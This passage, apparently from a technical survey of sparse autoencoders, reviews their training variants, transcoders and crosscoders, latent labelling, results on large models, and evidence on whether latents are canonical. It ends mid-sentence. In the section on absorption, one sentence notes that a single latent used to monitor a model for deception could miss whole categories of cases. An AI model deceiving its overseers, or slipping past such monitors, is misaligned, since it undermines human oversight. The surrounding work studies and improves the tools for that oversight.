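Some latents stop firing during training. ReLU is flat below zero, so a latent that never fires gets no signal from the reconstruction error about how to change, and it usually stays dead. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, and called a latent dead if it didn't fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. By that test about 2%, 35% and 65% were dead, so the largest dictionary had only about 12 million working latents. (Some may just have been rare. A latent for something that occurs once in 100 million tokens would usually count as dead.)

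Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead latents to match activations that the SAE reconstructed poorly. Gao and colleagues initialized each latent's encoder direction to equal its decoder direction, and added a loss term that trained dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the working ones. With these two changes, only 7% of the latents in a 16-million-latent dictionary were dead. Up to 90% of latents died in their tests without any remedy.

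### Shrinkage and the variants that avoid it

The L1 penalty is meant to limit how many latents are active, but it also makes the active ones too weak. Suppose an activation contains a latent's direction with strength $a$, and no other active latent overlaps with it. The latent's share of the loss is

$$(a-f)^2 + \lambda f,$$

which is lowest at $f = a - \lambda/2$, or at 0 if that is negative. With $a = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, the SAE rebuilds $\tfrac12$ instead of 1, although it could have rebuilt the input perfectly. Researchers call this shrinkage.

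**Gated SAEs** split the encoder's single calculation into one that determines whether a latent is active and one that determines how strongly. Only the first carries the L1 penalty. Both use the same direction with a different scale and offset, so gating adds few parameters. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues found that gating removed shrinkage and achieved similar fidelity with about half as many active latents. Correcting only the strengths in an ordinary SAE closed a small part of the gap, so the L1 penalty had evidently led to worse directions as well. Human raters who didn't know which SAE a latent came from found the two kinds about equally interpretable.

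**TopK SAEs** keep the $k$ largest latents and set the rest to zero, so researchers choose L0 directly instead of using a sparsity penalty. To test for shrinkage, Gao and colleagues froze the decoder and the choice of active latents, then looked for the latent strengths that gave the lowest reconstruction error. These were higher on average than the strengths the encoder had produced in ReLU SAEs, but not in TopK SAEs. The drawback of TopK is that every token gets exactly $k$ latents, regardless of how much there is to represent.

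**JumpReLU SAEs** let the number vary. Suppose a latent's dot product is about 5 when its feature is present, and anywhere from $-1$ to 1 when it is absent. An ordinary ReLU lets the small positive values through. Subtracting 1 with the bias would remove them but would also reduce the 5 to 4. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give each latent a threshold instead. Values below it become zero, and values above it pass unchanged:

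$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The penalty is now $\lambda$ times the number of active latents, whatever their strength. A latent of strength $a$ that overlaps with no others reduces the squared error by $a^2$ and adds $\lambda$ to the penalty, so using it lowers the total loss when $a > \sqrt\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.04$, the best threshold is 0.2. An active latent keeps its full value.

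Thresholds are hard to train because a slight change in $\theta$ has no effect on almost any single activation, so the gradient is zero. The average loss over many tokens does change, because some values are close enough to the threshold to end up on the other side of it. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues estimate that change from the values in a narrow window around $\theta$. On Gemma 2 9B, their JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations more faithfully than gated SAEs at the same L0, and at least as faithfully as TopK SAEs. Both JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than gated SAEs did. Such latents tend to be hard to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of 131,000.

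**Matryoshka SAEs**, which take their name from Russian nesting dolls, address a problem of width. One specialized latent is sparser than two general ones, so wide dictionaries tend to replace a general latent with many specialized ones, a tendency called splitting. One of Bricken and colleagues' larger dictionaries has over a hundred latents that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. Matryoshka training puts the latents in a fixed order and adds up the reconstruction errors of several nested dictionaries, such as the first 1,000 latents, the first 4,000 and then all of them:

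$$L = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat x_{1\ldots m}\rVert^2 + \text{sparsity penalty}.$$

The early latents are trained to rebuild activations as well as possible without the later ones, which discourages narrow early latents. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) used this training in *Gemma Scope 2* but still list whether it solves splitting as an open question.

### Transcoders and crosscoders

An SAE describes the activation at one point in the model, but doesn't show how the model computes the activation at the next. For example, training one SAE on the input to an MLP layer and another on its output doesn't show which input latents produced which output latents.

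A transcoder learns that step. Its encoder takes the MLP layer's input $x$, but training compares its output with the MLP layer's output $y$:

$$\hat y = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad L = \lVert y - \hat y\rVert^2 + \text{sparsity penalty}.$$

A transcoder latent is built much like an ungated neuron. It reads along one direction in the residual stream and writes along another. But there can be far more latents than neurons, and only a few latents are active at once. Transcoders are useful for studying circuits because the direct connections between latents in different layers are linear when the attention patterns are held fixed. However, training only requires a transcoder to match the layer's output, so it may compute that output differently from the neurons.

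McDougall and colleagues mostly use skip transcoders, which add a term $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$ to the output. Part of what an MLP layer does is close to linear, and $W_{\text{skip}}$ can account for that part without using up latents. In their tests, adding this term lowered the error at the same L0.

A crosscoder learns features from several layers together. A feature that one layer adds to the residual stream usually remains there in later layers, so separate SAEs at four layers may learn it four times. A crosscoder has one latent for it, with a separate decoder direction for each layer. In the Gemma Scope 2 version, each latent takes its input from one layer and reconstructs only that layer and later ones, so later layers can't help to explain earlier ones. Researchers have also trained crosscoders on two models at once. A cross-layer transcoder combines the crosscoder with the transcoder,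 using latents that help to predict the MLP outputs of several layers.

### Labelling latents

Training doesn't label the directions it produces. Researchers usually have a language model write a description of each latent, as OpenAI did for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, but scoring these descriptions is harder than generating them.

Cunningham and colleagues also used OpenAI's score, the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Bricken and colleagues drew half of their test passages evenly from the latent's whole range of activation, rather than concentrating on the strongest activations. They also correlated the ranks of the activations instead of their values, so that a few large activations couldn't dominate the score. In a separate test, they checked whether a model could use a label written from the activating text to pick out the output tokens that the latent makes more likely.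 The model was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where guessing gives 50%.

Other scores need less computation. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well a label fits the activating text, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). McDougall and colleagues mixed passages that activate the latent with passages that don't, and asked a model to sort them using the label.

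A label that is too broad can pass most of these tests, as "ships" would for the *Titanic* neuron. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scores well. In their terms, it has high recall, because it covers nearly everything the feature fires on, but low precision, because the feature doesn't fire on most uses of the word.

The problem is worse for rarer latents. Suppose a latent fires on 10 tokens in a million, and its label fits 1,000 tokens, including those 10. The label's precision is 1%. But a test on the 10 active tokens and 1,000 random inactive ones would include only about one of the other 990 tokens that fit the label, so the label would look 91% precise. Testing on text that fits the label would reveal the error, but Templeton and colleagues say they had trouble doing this rigorously, partly because it's hard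 to collect unbiased text about a concept.

Gao and colleagues also ran a stricter test on GPT-2 small, one that penalizes a label both for activations it misses and for those it wrongly predicts. They labeled latents with short token patterns, such as a particular word after any other word, and predicted every latent's activation from its label. They then put the resulting reconstruction into the model and measured the model's loss. The labels accounted for more of the model's performance than pairs of adjacent tokens could, but such simple patterns can't describe abstract latents.

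### Results in small models

Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, which have 512 and 1,024 dimensions. They compared the label scores of 150 latents with those of the stream's own coordinates, random directions, and directions from two older methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). In the early layers the latents scored much higher than all of these. By layer 4 they scored about the same as the ICA directions, and in the last layer they scored hardly better than the alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that latents in later layers may be easier to explain by their effects on the output, which the labelling model wasn't given.

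The scores were also low in absolute terms. The first five latents of one dictionary scored between $-0.11$ and 0.57, and the label "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19. There is also no reason to expect the residual stream's coordinates to be meaningful, so outscoring them is weak evidence that latents would outscore neurons.

Some latents were easy to interpret. One fired on apostrophes, and ablating it mainly lowered the model's score for "s" as the next token, as in "let's". Other latents fired on the apostrophes in "I'll" and "don't".

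Bricken and colleagues made a direct comparison with neurons. They had first tried to train models with clean neurons, by forcing activations to be so sparse that at most one neuron fired at a time. This ruled out superposition, but neurons still responded to several things. They explain why with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three tokens, for an average loss of

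$$\tfrac34 \ln 3 \approx 0.82 .$$

If the neuron fires for two features, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training on next-token prediction can therefore favour mixed neurons even when there is no superposition. This adds to the explanations for mixed neurons in the earlier discussion of toy models.

They then trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons, and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 latents. One latent responded to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens were in Arabic script, but they made up 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired, and 98% of those on which it fired strongly. No single neuron responded to Arabic script in the same way. The neuron whose activations correlated most with the latent's responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and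 at least 27 neurons contributed noticeably to the latent's direction. An SAE trained on a second transformer, with different random starting weights, had a latent whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the Arabic-script latent.

In a broader comparison, one of the authors rated the interpretability of 412 ranges of activation from 162 latents and neurons, without knowing which were latents and which were neurons. The median score was 12 out of 14 for latents and 0 for neurons. Cammarata cites this 0, which meant that the rater couldn't even guess what the neuron represented. The difference is large, but it comes from one rater, one tiny model and a demanding procedure. The rater saw examples from the whole range of activation because Bricken and colleagues thought that many neurons look interpretable only when judged by their strongest activations. Cammarata gives weak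 activations less importance, and his weighting would probably have raised the neurons' scores.

A dictionary might also reflect patterns in the text instead of anything the model learned. As a control, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the transformer's weights and trained an SAE on the resulting activations. Many of its latents responded to single tokens, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of the rest. Some of the apparent structure therefore comes from the text alone, but not all of it.

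Replacing the MLP activations with the SAE's reconstruction recovered 79% of the improvement in loss that the MLP layer provides. A dictionary of 131,072 latents with a weaker penalty recovered 94.5%.

### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

It was unclear whether sparse dictionaries would work in large models. Templeton and colleagues trained three of them on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in March 2024. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations.

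The best-known latent, from the largest dictionary, responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are nearly all on references to the bridge, and some weaker ones are on other bridges, monuments and San Francisco landmarks. It also fires on descriptions of the bridge in Chinese, Russian and Greek, and on pictures of it, even though Templeton and colleagues trained the dictionary only on text. When they held the latent at ten times its highest normal activation, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

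That shows the direction affects the model's behavior, but ten times the normal maximum is a very large push. A latent for errors in code gives better evidence, because Templeton and colleagues tested both raising and lowering it. The latent fired on a misspelled variable in Python, C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. Raising it made the model output an error message for correct code. Setting it to a large negative value made the model predict the output that faulty code would have given without the fault.

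They also found that 82% of a random sample of latents from the smallest dictionary had activations that didn't correlate above 0.3 with those of any neuron in an earlier layer, so the SAE wasn't simply rediscovering neurons. Random latents also had better label scores on average than random neurons. This may be partly because latents fire rarely, since McDougall and colleagues later found that even within one dictionary, latents that fire less often get somewhat better scores.

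The dictionaries were far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own latent depended mostly on how often it occurred in text. A dictionary was more likely than not to include a concept if its frequency was above roughly one over the number of working latents, or about once in 12 million tokens for the largest dictionary. By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion working latents to have an even chance of including a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. A concept without its own latent can still be represented by a combination of others. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

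A month later, Gao and colleagues described a TopK dictionary of 16 million latents, trained on 40 billion tokens of activations from five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, the loss rose to that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute. By the measure Bricken and colleagues had used, the same dictionary recovered 98.2% of the loss. The 10% figure is much more informative, because the older measure compares the reconstruction with setting the activations to zero. Setting the whole residual stream to zero damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

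Gao and colleagues found that larger language models need wider dictionaries to reach the same error. Their error curves also fit better with a constant term that remains at any width, which suggests that some of the activation isn't a sparse sum of directions. In smaller dictionaries for GPT-2 small, ablating a latent affected the equivalent of 10–14% of the possible output tokens, compared with about 60% for ablating a residual stream coordinate. They also say that a large fraction of the randomly sampled activations, especially in GPT-4, were not yet clearly about one thing.

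### Gemma Scope and open dictionaries

Outsiders couldn't do much with dictionaries for Claude or GPT-4, because they didn't have the models. Gao and colleagues released their code and a set of dictionaries for GPT-2 small. In 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large collection of JumpReLU SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models.

Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers the five Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, as well as transcoders. Most have about 16,000 or 256,000 latents, and four layers of each model have residual stream SAEs with a million. The target L0 ranges from 10 to 150. The release also includes crosscoders for all five models and cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest.

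McDougall and colleagues penalized latents that fired too often, which removed every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens. They also adapted each dictionary to the chat version of its model by training the dictionary further on that version's responses to users' prompts. This took less compute than training a new dictionary, and it lets researchers compare the same latents before and after chat training.

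The release makes it much easier to check claims about latents, since anyone can download the model and the dictionary together. By the time it came out, its makers had lowered their expectations of the method. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the Google DeepMind team says it has given fundamental research on tools like SAEs a lower priority. McDougall and colleagues ask other researchers to find tasks on which SAEs can compete with simple baselines, and to test how robust claims about SAE latents are.

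## Tests of whether latents are real units of the model

Training always produces a dictionary, and people can label many of its latents. Those latents may be units that the language model computes with, or just one of many equally good codes for its activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). If a model has canonical units and SAEs find them, the latents shouldn't depend much on the details of SAE training. Researchers have therefore varied the random seed, the width and even the language model to see how the latents change.

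### Retraining with another seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed for the initial weights. Latents come in no particular order, so they paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize their average cosine similarity (the dot product of two directions of length 1). They did this separately for the encoder directions and the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. Unrelated directions in a space of this size almost never have a similarity close to 0.7.

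Two SAEs trained with different seeds shared 42% of their 32,768 latents for an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, and 30% of their 131,072 latents for Llama 3 8B. Across nine seeds, about 35% of the Pythia latents still appeared in only one SAE. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as one that fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and whose label scored 0.87 out of 1. On average, though, latents that recurred across more seeds had better label scores.

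The overlap fell with wider dictionaries and more active latents per token, and rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more latents than TopK SAEs did. Earlier work on GPT-2, including *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), had found training robust to the seed, possibly because it used ReLU SAEs with fewer latents.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tested whether unstable latents, those that fail to recur in other SAEs, matter. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent had a close match in the others. Most latents recurred in nearly every SAE or in almost none, and the average recurrence rate was about 75%. Unstable latents fired less often, so to compensate, the researchers removed four of them for every stable one.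 Removing the stable latents still damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more. The labels of unstable latents were also more often about spelling, with 39% containing the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable latents.

Gerasimov and colleagues also argue that many unstable latents are different descriptions of the same subspace. Suppose a model uses every direction in some plane. One SAE might cover the plane with latents at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another with latents at 60°, 180° and 300°. Both can rebuild any vector in the plane, but the best match for each latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so by the usual test the two SAEs have no latents in common. In GPT-2, the space spanned by one seed's unstable latents fit the unstable latents of other seeds well. But that space was equivalent to about 60% of the available dimensions, and a random subspace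 of that size would capture about 60% of the squared length of an average vector, so only a fit well above 60% is evidence for their explanation.

### Massive activations

The residual stream's few very large coordinates cause a different kind of instability. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied ten language models in which a single direction, the first principal component, accounted for 70–99.9% of the variance of the middle-layer activations. This direction comes from massive activations, which are huge values on a few tokens that draw attention heads towards those tokens.

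Let this direction be $(1, 0)$ and the activation $(120, 0)$. An SAE can rebuild it with one latent along $(1, 0)$ at strength 120, or with two latents along $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$ at strength 100 each, because their second coordinates cancel. TopK training doesn't favor either solution as long as both fit within its limit on active latents. There are infinitely many such combinations, and each seed produces a different one. These latents also look extremely important, because removing one of the pair leaves $(60, -80)$ or $(60, 80)$, which has a large error in the second coordinate, where the original activation was zero.

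Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. In five of the models, only 5–11% of the top 50 latents recurred under another seed, compared with 47–63% of the whole dictionary. The apparent conflict with Gerasimov and colleagues is limited to the very top of the ranking. The latents that rebuild the dominant direction make up about 1% of the working latents, and across the whole dictionary more important latents recur slightly more often.

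An L1 penalty favours the single aligned latent because, in the example, the penalty is 120 for that latent and 200 for the pair. Adding a small L1 penalty to TopK training on GPT-2 raised the recurrence of the top 50 latents from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction error. Another remedy, subtracting the dominant direction before the SAE and adding it back afterwards, raised the recurrence of the top 50 from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. Across whole dictionaries, however, the share of recurring latents stayed between 44% and 68%. Massive activations therefore explain why the latents that seem most important are unreliable, but they don't explain most of what Paulo and Belrose found.

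They also make variance explained, a common measure of reconstruction, misleading. If one direction holds 99.9% of the variance, an SAE can explain that much by rebuilding only that direction. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside the dominant direction. When they left that direction out for published dictionaries, the unexplained share typically doubled for Gemma Scope 2 but hardly changed for the original Gemma Scope.

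### Splitting and absorption

When general latents split into narrower ones in wide dictionaries, the split can be harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a Gemma Scope dictionary with one latent for tokens that start with a capital L and another for tokens that start with a lowercase l. Someone who wants to detect tokens that start with either form can use both latents.

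They also found a worse problem, which is that a latent for a specific word can absorb a more general feature. One latent in another Gemma Scope dictionary seemed to respond to tokens that start with S, but it didn't fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the general latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added about as much of the S direction as the general latent did. Ablating the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's ability to name the word's first letter, but ablating it had little effect if they removed the S direction from it first.

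A sparsity penalty can favor a general latent that fails to activate on some tokens that have its feature. If "starts with S" has the direction $g = (1, 0)$ and "short" has the direction $s = (0, 1)$, the token "short" has the activation $g + s = (1, 1)$. A dictionary with latents along $g$ and $s$ needs both to reconstruct this activation, for a total L1 penalty of 2. A dictionary with latents along $g$ and $(g+s)/\sqrt2$ needs only the second, for a penalty of $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. The general latent must then be zero on "short", which the encoder direction $g - s$ achieves by giving 1 on other S words and $1 - 1 = 0$ on "short". Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the second is sparser, and its general latent has an exception that nobody would guess from its top passages. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on artificial data with one general and one specific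 feature, and it learned this solution.

They found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the general latent doesn't activate at all and one other latent clearly takes its place. They also couldn't measure absorption in the later layers, where attention has already copied the spelling information to another token. Because of absorption, someone who uses a single latent to monitor a model for something like deception could miss whole categories of cases. A linear probe identified first letters better than the SAE latents did.

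### The argument that no width is right

Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 latents, trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small. When they added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one, those unlike anything in the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstructions. For example, the 1,536-latent SAE had a latent for "make sure", while the nearest latents in the 768-latent SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. In all, 657 of the 1,536 latents had no close match in the smaller SAE. The smaller SAE was therefore missing some features, rather than describing the same features more coarsely.

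"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether latents can be broken into smaller parts by training a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large SAE, in place of activations. This meta-SAE described each latent as a sum of about four of its 2,304 units. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into units for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only the labels of a latent's units, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time.

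They explain this with coloured shapes. An SAE can represent three colours and three shapes with six latents, two of which are active for each object. A wider SAE can have nine latents, one for each combination, such as "blue square", so only one is active per object. Because sparsity favours the second dictionary, widening an SAE can replace atomic latents with composite ones. They conclude that no single width gives a complete and atomic set of latents, and that people should choose the width that suits their task.

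This is good evidence against treating any one dictionary as final, but weaker evidence that the large SAE's latents are composites. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the latents' directions, so the Einstein latent may also have a component that it doesn't share with other latents. A model could also have a separate Einstein feature whose direction overlaps with those for science and Germany because these topics have similar effects on its predictions.

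### Atomic features and the recovery principle

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that stable units exist and that large enough dictionaries find them. They assume that a model builds every representation as

$$f(x) = z_1(x)\,a_1 + z_2(x)\,a_2 + \dots + z_M(x)\,a_M,$$

with at most $K$ of the strengths $z_i$ above zero and directions $a_i$ distinct enough that one can work out the strengths from $f(x)$. They call the features in this sum atoms. They prove that, if the atoms occur in a rich enough variety of combinations, no other dictionary can describe every $f(x)$ exactly with fewer active units, and one with fewer units in total would sometimes need at least twice as many active at once.

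The blue-square dictionary doesn't contradict the theorem, even though it needs only one active latent where the atoms need two, because the theorem requires strengths to vary independently. If an object can be very blue and only slightly square, its activation might be $2 \times \text{blue} + 1 \times \text{square}$, which no multiple of $\text{blue} + \text{square}$ equals. The composite latent is exact only when both features are simply on or off. Much of the disagreement with Leask and colleagues therefore depends on how much the strengths of a model's features vary, which researchers could measure.

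Their second result, the recovery principle, covers dictionaries that are too small to hold every atom. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the $i$th most common atom is present. A well-trained dictionary with $m$ latents and the right sparsity recovers atom $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_j,$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $m$. The sum is the total frequency of the atoms that don't fit. When it is small compared with $p_i$, getting atom $i$ wrong would cost more than all the unavoidable errors put together. As $m$ grows the sum shrinks, so a larger dictionary should keep the common atoms of a smaller one and add rarer ones.

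The guarantee is weak. If $p_i$ falls as $1/i^2$, the sum is about $1/m$ and the theorem covers roughly the first $\sqrt{m/C}$ atoms. With $C = 1$, it covers about 64 atoms for a dictionary of 4,096 latents and 362 for one of 131,072. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share in simulations, but the theorem doesn't predict how many latents should persist in practice.

They tested the theory on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, with TopK SAEs of nine widths from 512 to 131,072. Of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 73% (Gemini) and 69% (Nemotron) had a match with a similarity of at least 0.7 in all five larger dictionaries. More common latents were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their latents, while the directions from principal component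 analysis mostly didn't match.

The theory also predicts that a general latent lost to splitting will return in a large enough dictionary. One example in the Gemini dictionaries is a latent for text that starts with "a". The table shows how often the best such latent fired on text with each of three possible two-letter beginnings.

| Latents in the dictionary | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
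| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had taken over most of the cases, and their directions still contained part of the "a" direction. But the researchers had also allowed more active latents in the wider dictionaries, from 32 in the smallest to 128 in the largest. When they allowed 128 in the smaller dictionaries too, the dip disappeared. Too strict a limit on active latents may therefore cause more of the splitting than width does.

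These results may not carry over to activations inside a language model. An embedding model turns a whole passage into one vector that people use to compare texts by meaning, and no later layer computes with it. A residual stream vector belongs to one token and also carries spelling, grammar, intermediate results and sometimes massive activations. Some of this may not be a sparse sum of directions. Chanin and colleagues studied residual streams and found that absorption increased as dictionaries grew from 16,000 to 65,000 latents. That increase could be the middle of the same dip, or it could continue however wide the dictionary gets. Peng and colleagues leave residual streams to future work, and the million-latent dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2 would be a good place to start.

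Persistence across dictionary widths also doesn't show that the features belong to the model, because it could come from the training data. If texts about jazz form a distinct cluster in that data, dictionaries of every width may have a jazz latent regardless of how the model processes those texts.

### Random transformers and random dictionaries

Researchers can control for this by training SAEs on a model that has learned nothing, as Bricken and colleagues did with their shuffled transformer. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. They trained SAEs on the original and randomized models, had a separate language model label the latents, and tested whether that language model could use the labels to tell which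 tokens activated them. In the larger models, the scores for random and trained transformers were similar. The scores fell to near chance only when each token received a new random embedding every time it occurred.

A random transformer still gives each token a fairly consistent vector, so an SAE can learn a latent for "dog" and a labelling model can describe it accurately. But when Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens each latent responded to, they found that latents in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, while those in the random models mostly responded to one or a few. They conclude that a high label score doesn't show that an SAE has found something the model learned, but they don't conclude that SAEs on trained models fail to find such things.

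Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model, Gemma 2 2B, but randomized the dictionary. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These SAEs did about as well as ordinary ones on label scores (0.88 against 0.90) and on editing single facts, but explained less of the variance (79% against 85%).

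This restriction still lets directions change substantially. A direction can be 0.8 times its starting point plus 0.6 times any perpendicular direction, so it can have a similarity of 0.6 with whatever direction training favours. Keeping the random directions completely fixed is a better control. This reduced the variance explained to 58% and the editing score from about 0.73 to about 0.6. But the best single latent for a concept, such as the topic of a news story, still classified text with 70% accuracy, the same as in the ordinary SAE. With 73,728 latents to choose from, one will often fit a concept fairly well by chance.

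Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at once. When the features' frequencies varied widely, as they seem to in language, all four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK SAEs recovered 43% of the true directions and the other three kinds only 7–9%, nearly all of them the most common ones. This fits the recovery principle, but it also shows that a dictionary can reconstruct activations well while missing most of the true directions. Recovery is probably harder in this test than in a real residual stream, where thousands of dimensions leave much more room between directions.

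### What the model loses

If a dictionary captured everything a model uses, replacing the activations with its reconstructions wouldn't hurt the model's predictions. Reconstructions from Leask and colleagues' smallest GPT-2 dictionary avoided 91.5% of the increase in loss caused by setting the activations to zero. The largest dictionary, 128 times as wide, avoided 98.0%, and the last doubling in width added only 0.2 percentage points.

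These percentages hide how much a small increase in loss matters. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, rising to 12 when its activations are zero, and a reconstruction raises it to 2.24. The recovered share is

$$\frac{12 - 2.24}{12 - 2} = 97.6\%.$$

But language models improve slowly with scale. If ten times the training compute lowers the loss by 11%, a model trained with a tenth of the compute would have a loss of about $2.0/0.89 = 2.25$. By this measure, using the reconstruction is equivalent to losing 90% of the training compute. This is why Gao and colleagues' dictionary for GPT-4 could look nearly perfect by one measure and poor by the other.

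The lost compute means that the latents alone can't fully explain the model's predictions. It doesn't mean that 90% of the features are missing, because many small errors in the strengths of correctly identified features, or a few missing features that matter on most tokens, could have the same effect.

### Measuring how well units separate concepts

None of these tests compares latents with the model's own coordinates, which dictionaries are meant to improve on. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, did this with labelled text. For each unit, they estimated the distribution of its activations on each of $k$ concepts, $f_1, \dots, f_k$, and calculated

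$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac1k\sum_i H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}},$$

where $M$ is the average of the $k$ distributions and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If a unit's activations have the same distribution for every concept, $D$ is 0. If the distributions don't overlap at all, it is 1.

On encyclopedia entries in 14 categories, the average score was 0.41 for Gemma 2 2B's own coordinates, 0.62 for a dictionary of about 16,000 latents and 0.68 for one of about 65,000. The latents also scored higher on parts of speech, named entities, news topics and emotions. However, the latents for different categories still overlapped. Of the 80 units with the highest average activation for each part of speech, 18% were shared by all four parts of speech in the smaller dictionary, compared with 38% for the model's coordinates.

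The comparison favours the latents in two ways. First, Fereidouni and colleagues use "neurons" to mean coordinates of the hidden state, which has no privileged basis, so the result doesn't show that latents separate concepts better than MLP neurons do. Second, they give a unit a score of 1 if it is active for only one concept. A latent that fired on a single passage would therefore count as perfectly monosemantic, and sparse latents are much more likely than dense coordinates to fire that rarely.

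### Which problems better training could fix

Removing one direction before training deals with most of the effects of massive activations, so they are a problem with current methods. The random controls mainly undermine the scores people use to judge dictionaries, so researchers can report the same scores for random models and random directions.

Seed instability is partly a training problem, because longer training and an L1 penalty both reduce it. But if a model uses a plane without preferred axes, no training method can make every seed produce the same latents, because no choice of axes is more correct than another. Similarly, wider dictionaries reduce some reconstruction error, but any part of the activations that isn't a sparse sum of directions will remain as error at any width.

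Because of absorption, sparsity and reconstruction accuracy can't determine which dictionary matches the model, even with perfect training and unlimited data. When "short" always comes with "starts with S" at a fixed strength, the clean dictionary and the absorbed one have the same number of latents and reconstruct equally well. An L1 penalty is lower for the absorbed one, while the training objective of a TopK SAE with latents to spare doesn't favor either. Choosing between them requires another criterion, such as the order that Matryoshka training imposes or evidence about what later layers read.

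## The shapes concepts take in activation space

If a model represents "is about France" with a single direction, as the linear representation hypothesis predicts, that direction should be the same in every context. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that the transformer architecture forces this.

### Does the architecture force linear readability?

The argument assumes that every layer adds its output to the residual stream, that the model uses the same weights at every token, and that some parts of the model take linear input from the stream. These include the unembedding and the part of an attention layer that determines what information to copy from a token, rather than which token to copy from.

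Let $W$ be the matrix of one of these linear parts and $h(c)$ the activation in context $c$. Saurez and colleagues call a feature $f$ "communicable" if it has the same value in at least two different contexts and some fixed vector $\phi$ recovers its value from the output of $W$:

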